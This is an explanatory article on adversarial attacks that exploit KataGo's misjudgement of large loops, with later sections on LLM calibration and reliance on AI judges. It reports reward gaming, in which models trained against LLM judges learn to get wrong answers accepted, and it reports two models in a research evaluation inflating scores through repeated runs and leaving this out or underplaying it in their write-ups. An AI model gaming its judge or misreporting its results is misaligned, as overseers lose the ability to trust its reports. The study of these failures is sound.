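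The ninth adversary had an advantage that most attackers would lack, because it had trained against every version of the victim along the way. To imitate an outsider, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim alone. Both did well against a short search and badly against a longer one:

- The first started from a version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on loops. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Its training had used 5% as much compute as the victim's.
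- The second started from the finished original adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

So the nine rounds provided some protection, at least when the victim searches for long enough. How much is hard to tell, because adversaries don't improve steadily. The original one made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked against long searches. These two adversaries had stopped improving, but they might have made a similar jump later. The ninth adversary shows that an attack exists that works against the final victim's long searches.

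The protection made the final victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original network beat it in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues still rate the victim well above any human at that setting.

### Changing the inside of the loop

All nine adversaries captured loops, but the details changed from round to round. The first kept a small living group inside the loop and got the victim to build a loop with an eye. The second made the inside group very large. In rounds four to six, the adversary took territory first and then let the victim invade, so that the victim cut off the inside group and closed the loop itself. The seventh and eighth built kos into the inside group. The ninth did this at first too, then switched to a small diamond of stones that the victim surrounded with a square.

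The adversary that started from the early version found a stranger trap, which was to get the victim to build a long loop with several bamboo joints in it. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other. After surrounding the loop, the adversary threatened to cut one of these joints. The victim made the routine connecting move, which filled the loop's last liberty, and the adversary captured the whole loop. The victim could have avoided this by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had a single liberty left.

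The network learned each variation of these attacks largely separately, although a person who understands one should understand them all. In most cases the defence is to capture the inside group before the loop runs out of liberties, and Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could do this almost every time.

The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that KataGo merely needed more games with loops, but it doesn't show that more varied games would also fail. At any one time, 18% of the victim's games were against a single adversary that repeated much the same attack, so the victim trained on many loops of one kind and few of others. A better test would use many different adversaries at once, but training adversaries is the step that needs the most compute.

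Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train adversaries with less compute. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of strategies, which might discover cyclic attacks without outside help. A program could also keep learning while someone attacks it. In all the experiments above, the victim's weights were frozen while the adversary trained, so the victim couldn't adapt to the attack. The researchers didn't test any of these ideas.

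### Replacing the convolutional network

More training can't help much if the network's design prevents it from judging loops. All the programs known to fail on loops used convolutional networks. *Vision transformer*, a FAR AI page, notes that each program could fail for a different reason, but that a shared cause seems more likely. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the convolutional design was that cause by building a program around a transformer instead.

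Their transformer divides the board into squares of two by two points. Because 19 is odd, it first adds an empty row and column, which gives 100 squares. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each square take in information from any other, and learned weights determine how much. A liberty on one side of a loop can therefore affect the calculation on the other side within a single layer.

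The program learned only from self-play games, starting with a 4-layer network and moving to 8 and then 16 layers. Its training took 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of the original KataGo network's. The training didn't include KataGo's specially chosen starting positions, so the program had no extra loops to learn from. With 65,536 visits per move, it ranked ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

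The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. It won by capturing loops, which usually surrounded a small group on a crowded board.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network easily, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger, but the convolutional network did so at a lower level of play, which suggests that the transformer was slightly more resistant at equal strength.

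"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" concludes that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, because a Go AI built with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network was also vulnerable. The experiment rules out convolution as the only cause, but convolution may still contribute to KataGo's errors, because two designs can fail on the same positions for different reasons.

Tseng and colleagues add the caveat that a much deeper transformer or another design might solve the problem. Sixteen layers may be too few to work out which stones are connected and how many liberties they share. If the network follows a chain a few stones at a time, it needs more layers for longer loops. In principle, sixteen layers could be plenty, because if each layer joined two stretches that earlier layers had already linked, the length would double every time and six layers would be enough for 64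 steps. But training may never find such a method.

Smaller boards provide some evidence on whether more layers would help, because their loops are shorter. The retrained adversary still beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and the researchers built an 11-by-11 position by hand that the program misjudged even with 512 visits of search. They infer that a few more layers would not help. This seems right, but the results are weaker evidence about a much deeper network. A ring along the edge of a full-size board has 72 stones, compared with 40 on an 11-by-11 board. If the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the length of the ring, the smaller board still needs more than half as many, and 16 layers could be too few for both.

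### A network that mixes both designs

A network can also combine convolution and attention. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares a ten-block convolutional network with a ten-block network in which three blocks use attention. Both learned from a million games between strong amateurs rather than from self-play.

The researchers took 24 games in which the original adversary had played KataGo and chose a position from each where the loop was already on the board. Each network played 30 games from every position. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44% of its games and the mixed network in 23.91%. Because each network's 720 games began from only 24 positions, these figures are less precise than they would be with 720 independent games, but the gap is large.

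The researchers also compared the networks' ownership predictions for the loops with the actual outcomes. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that predicted 0 for every point, meaning that either side might own it, would score exactly 1. Attention therefore removed much of the confident error, but the mixed network's predictions were still no better on average than predicting 0 everywhere.

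This is good evidence that a network's design affects how badly it misjudges loops, but weak evidence that the mixed design would resist an attack, because the adversary had trained against KataGo, not against these networks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked almost immune to the original adversary before that adversary had trained against it.

The convolutional network had never trained on self-play games, yet it still misjudged the loops. Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely cause of the error after their transformer failed. The convolutional network is much weaker than KataGo, which may explain some of its losses, but it is harder to explain in this way why its ownership predictions were confidently wrong about these particular groups. Self-play may make the error worse or help it persist, but a network can evidently learn it from human games, where large loops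 are also rare.

### KataGo's transformers in 2026

When Tseng and colleagues ran their experiment, transformers seemed poorly suited to Go. Their small convolutional network learned faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended up about as strong as the 8-layer one, which had five times as many weights. KataGo's developers have since made transformers work much better. According to KataGo's training site, the project first officially released transformers in July 2026, then added them to its main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to them. By November, the highest-rated network in the run was a transformer.

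The project expects further gains. On 15 September it reported that training was going well, but that problems in the process were probably keeping the transformers weaker than they should be. The developers were experimenting with fixes. AI Sensei, a commercial service that analyses players' games, adopted the strongest transformer in August and reported fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it gave no figures and didn't mention loops.

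No published test seems to show how KataGo's transformers handle cyclic groups, and the older results point in both directions. Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows that attention doesn't prevent the error. But their program had a tiny fraction of KataGo's training and no specially added positions with loops, whereas KataGo's main run has used such positions since 2022. The mixed network's results suggest that attention could help KataGo learn more from these positions. Wu has said he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with loops.

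The new network probably isn't the much deeper transformer that Tseng and colleagues had in mind. If its name follows KataGo's usual convention, it has 11 blocks with 768 channels, while their transformer had 16 layers with 384. That would make it wider but not clearly deeper, although one block can contain several layers. Its greater strength in ordinary games doesn't show that it is harder to exploit, since both of Tseng and colleagues' test networks became easier to exploit as they improved.

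The most recent network from KataGo's main run with a published test against a newly trained adversary dates from May 2024. Wu called the problem unsolved in March 2026, four months before the first official release with transformers. Running the old adversaries against the new networks would be a useful first check that takes little computation. If the new networks lost, that would show the weakness remains. Winning would be much weaker evidence that it is gone, because KataGo's repaired networks also beat the old adversaries but then lost to new ones trained against them.

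## What the Go case implies for trusting an AI's assessment of itself

A 99% win rate from one of KataGo's newest networks looks the same whether or not the network has learned to judge loops. A similar problem arises with any system that reports how sure it is. Accurate confidence on familiar cases is only weak evidence that the system's confidence will be accurate on kinds of cases that were rare in its training. Asking the same model to check its answer may add little, because the check can repeat the error.

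How much a check helps depends on which errors the checker misses. Suppose a program gets 1% of its answers wrong. If a checker approves 5% of wrong answers, whatever the error, then 0.05% of all answers are wrong and still pass. If the checker tends to miss the same errors the program makes, it might approve 90% of the wrong answers. Then 0.9% of all answers are wrong and still pass, compared with 1% without a check.

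### The conditions behind the failure

KataGo's failure had several causes. Large loops were rare in its training games, and both sides in those games had the same blind spot, as did other programs. One network supplied both the moves and the win-rate estimates, and it learned both from self-play. An opponent also deliberately set out to create loops.

Rarity is the most general of these conditions, since any system that learns from examples is trained on too few of some kinds. Similar networks trained on similar data are also likely to share blind spots.

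AI systems differ in how far the part that judges is trained together with the part that acts. The rules of Go give an exact score for a finished game, so KataGo's training didn't depend on anyone's opinion of who had won. The training could still go wrong when both sides in a game missed the same capture. A system that learns from its own verdicts has less protection than KataGo had, and one that learns to write programs using other people's tests has more, at least against the errors those tests cover.

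Any process that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones will favour candidates that the scorer overrates, even when no person or hostile program is acting as the opponent.

### Stated confidence on unfamiliar and harder tasks

Language models can estimate their chance of solving a problem, and researchers can compare these estimates with the results. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with open problems, which have no published solution for the model to recall. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks.

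The team excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The forecasts for the other 87 implied about 54 successes, but the model resolved nine. The proof checker Lean verified the solutions.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
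| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. Its forecasts still ranked the problems usefully. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and only five of the other 70.

A mathematician could discount all these forecasts and still start with the highest-rated problems. That wouldn't work in Go, because KataGo can give a loop that will be captured the same 99% estimate as a safe group, and discounting both estimates would still leave them equal.

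The study's design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model chose the problems using its own forecasts, which favours problems it overrated, much as a search that picks the highest-rated move favours overrated moves. Several problems also had similar proofs, so the results weren't independent. The study included no familiar problems for comparison, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from unfamiliarity.

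Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, varied the difficulty of a single task. In their LifeEval test, the model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at death. It also estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability for any guess.

At a radius of one year, the 11 models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 points between the hardest and easiest questions, while the true probability rose by 82, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

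An average across all questions can hide overconfidence that increases with difficulty. Across LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. Their overconfidence still tended to increase with difficulty, though much less than it did for the other six models.

These results support reporting calibration separately for different types of case, but they are weak evidence about rare cases, because a hard question isn't necessarily unfamiliar and the models may well have seen the life tables in training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

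More capable models aren't always better at assessing themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, although calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on coding tasks. Newer and larger models typically didn't predict more accurately, but Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one version to the next.

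### When a model learns from a judge

Developers often use one language model to score another's output, especially when no exact test exists. The scoring model plays a role similar to KataGo's value estimate, and a model trained to earn high scores can learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, answer school maths problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the model more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou also suppressed the model's reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of errors to exploit.

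After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy didn't grow. The gap therefore grew because of the judge's reward rather than the training method.

Other judges were also more likely to accept the new wrong answers, although none of them had taken part in the training:

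| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row resembles the agreement between KataGo and Leela Zero about loops, but related errors explain only part of it. After training, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers. They would have agreed on about 497 even if their errors had been unrelated, because each accepted so many. The excess over chance was larger when Zhou tested judges on computer programs, where all three accepted 16.4% of the wrong ones, 2.4 times as many as unrelated errors would produce.

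The judge could solve most of the maths problems itself. Telling it to recompute the answer hardly helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%.

This repair is unlikely to work for KataGo. Zhou proves that if a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. KataGo's error rate on the loops it misjudges is close to 100%, so the limit offers no protection. For KataGo, solving the problem first would mean searching, and the search relies on the same network.

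A separate judge can also fail. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026), who was not part of the Go research, trained two small models on school maths problems using rewards from various judges. In one typical combination, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 combinations. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but brought no clear gain for the smaller one, so the judges don't fully explain the smaller model's poor results.

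Stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of them, while the others accepted more than three quarters. In one answer that even the best judge accepted, the reasoning was correct except that it gave 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28.

Like the Go case, these experiments have a judge with blind spots and a process that exploits them, but they don't reproduce how rarely the errors appear in Go. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training began, so a modest random sample would have exposed the problem. In Go, the misjudged positions hardly ever came up until someone deliberately played to reach them.

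A good test score may not protect a judge from this process. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's agreement with a reference judge on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it would work in training. Some of the models they trained also learned to get high scores from stronger judges not used in their training. Correcting known errors has limits too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of refining a judge's instructions for rating code, which fitted the judge to the ten examples used for tuning rather than to human judgement in general. Similarly, KataGo remained vulnerable to new loops after training on known ones.

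### When a model reports on its own research

A model can also overstate its success in words. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a method for training language models. The evaluators compared the results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen.

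Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the evaluators adjusted for its slower training and excluded improvements from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups still implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

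The result resembles KataGo's false confidence, but the cause is different. The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye don't settle whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but someone who reads the transcripts can still find the problem. KataGo doesn't seem to have a better estimate than the one it reports, so inspecting its search would mostly reveal more positions with a 99% win rate.

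Models don't always overrate their work so badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which AI agents spent up to six days on questions from unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. One agent had reviewed its own paper over ten rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The self-reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but they were still too mild, mostly giving a "weak reject". The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their review tools.

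### How much one weakness in Go can show

Wang and colleagues' result refutes the general claim that superhuman average skill guarantees reliability in the worst case, since one counterexample is enough to do that. But loops are a rare shape in a single board game, so the result can't show how common such failures are elsewhere or whether a medical or legal system has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest attacking strong programs in other games to find out.

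Tseng and colleagues argue that reliability should have been easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing well doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attack. They conclude that reliability will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

That is plausible for systems that face determined attackers, but Go also puts an AI at a disadvantage in some ways. KataGo has to move or pass in every position, whereas another system might refer a doubtful case to a person. Its opponent chooses half the moves in a game of 200 or more, and one misjudged group can decide the result. The Go case is therefore a reason to test other systems, but only those tests can show how reliable the systems are.

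Sceptics can also object that an optimised attack isn't ordinary use. If Wu is right that large loops occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, someone who reviews ten games a week would see one about once every two years at most, and can reasonably trust most 99% estimates. But a service that analysed a million games a day could encounter up to 1,000 of them a day.

In other systems, ordinary use can include optimisation against a judge, as when the judge picks the best of several outputs. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let a judge choose among them, with no further training. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for its choice from all 16. The chosen programs passed only slightly more often, 29% of the time instead of 27%. The Go adversary needed about a million games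 to learn its attack, while 16 attempts per problem were enough to select for the judge's errors.

People have blind spots too, but a player who has lost a large loop once or twice will usually start watching for the trap. KataGo's network doesn't change during play, so the same trap can work repeatedly. By contrast, when *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gave language models their own past successes and failures, several became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt.

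### Checks that would have exposed the loops

Reporting calibration separately for each type of case would have made the error much easier to detect. In the earlier invented example, a test that pooled all positions rated 99% needed about 45,000 games to reveal a problem. Ten games would be enough if they all started from the misjudged positions, where KataGo's true win rate was only 5%. KataGo would usually lose nine or ten of them, whereas a program with a true 99% chance of winning each game would lose three or more in only about one of every 9,000 such tests.

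The games would need an opponent who plays the capture, which another copy of KataGo may not do. The results therefore have to come from outside the model, as they did when Lean checked the proofs and the original authors graded the agents' papers. An amateur who knew the attack could have played against KataGo. For the simplest capturing races, a short program that counts liberties would have been enough. Matches against Leela Zero, which shares the weakness, would probably have missed the error.

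A tester also has to know which type of position to examine. Wu had tried some loops by hand, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in years of public use. Their deliberate search for failures found it without any instructions about loops. Such a search can be expensive, and finding nothing doesn't prove that a system is safe.

Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three measures of resistance: whether people can avoid the mistakes that make the program lose, how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary, and whether the program can overcome its weakness by computing more during play. The original KataGo network did badly on the first, since even a beginner might have found some of the moves that would have saved the game. On the second, its developers could have reported that training a successful adversary took only 14% of the computation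 used to train the network.

Changing one thing at a time can show what a wrong estimate depends on. Zhou kept the question and candidate answer the same but had the judge write its own answer before comparing. In Go, changing one stone can break a loop without changing which groups are alive, yet KataGo's evaluation changes completely. An automatic test of thousands of such edits might have found the flaw before anyone suspected that loops were the cause, provided that some of the positions contained loops and a reliable outside check confirmed that the edits didn't change which groups were alive. The developers would then have known to test calibration separately on positions with large loops.
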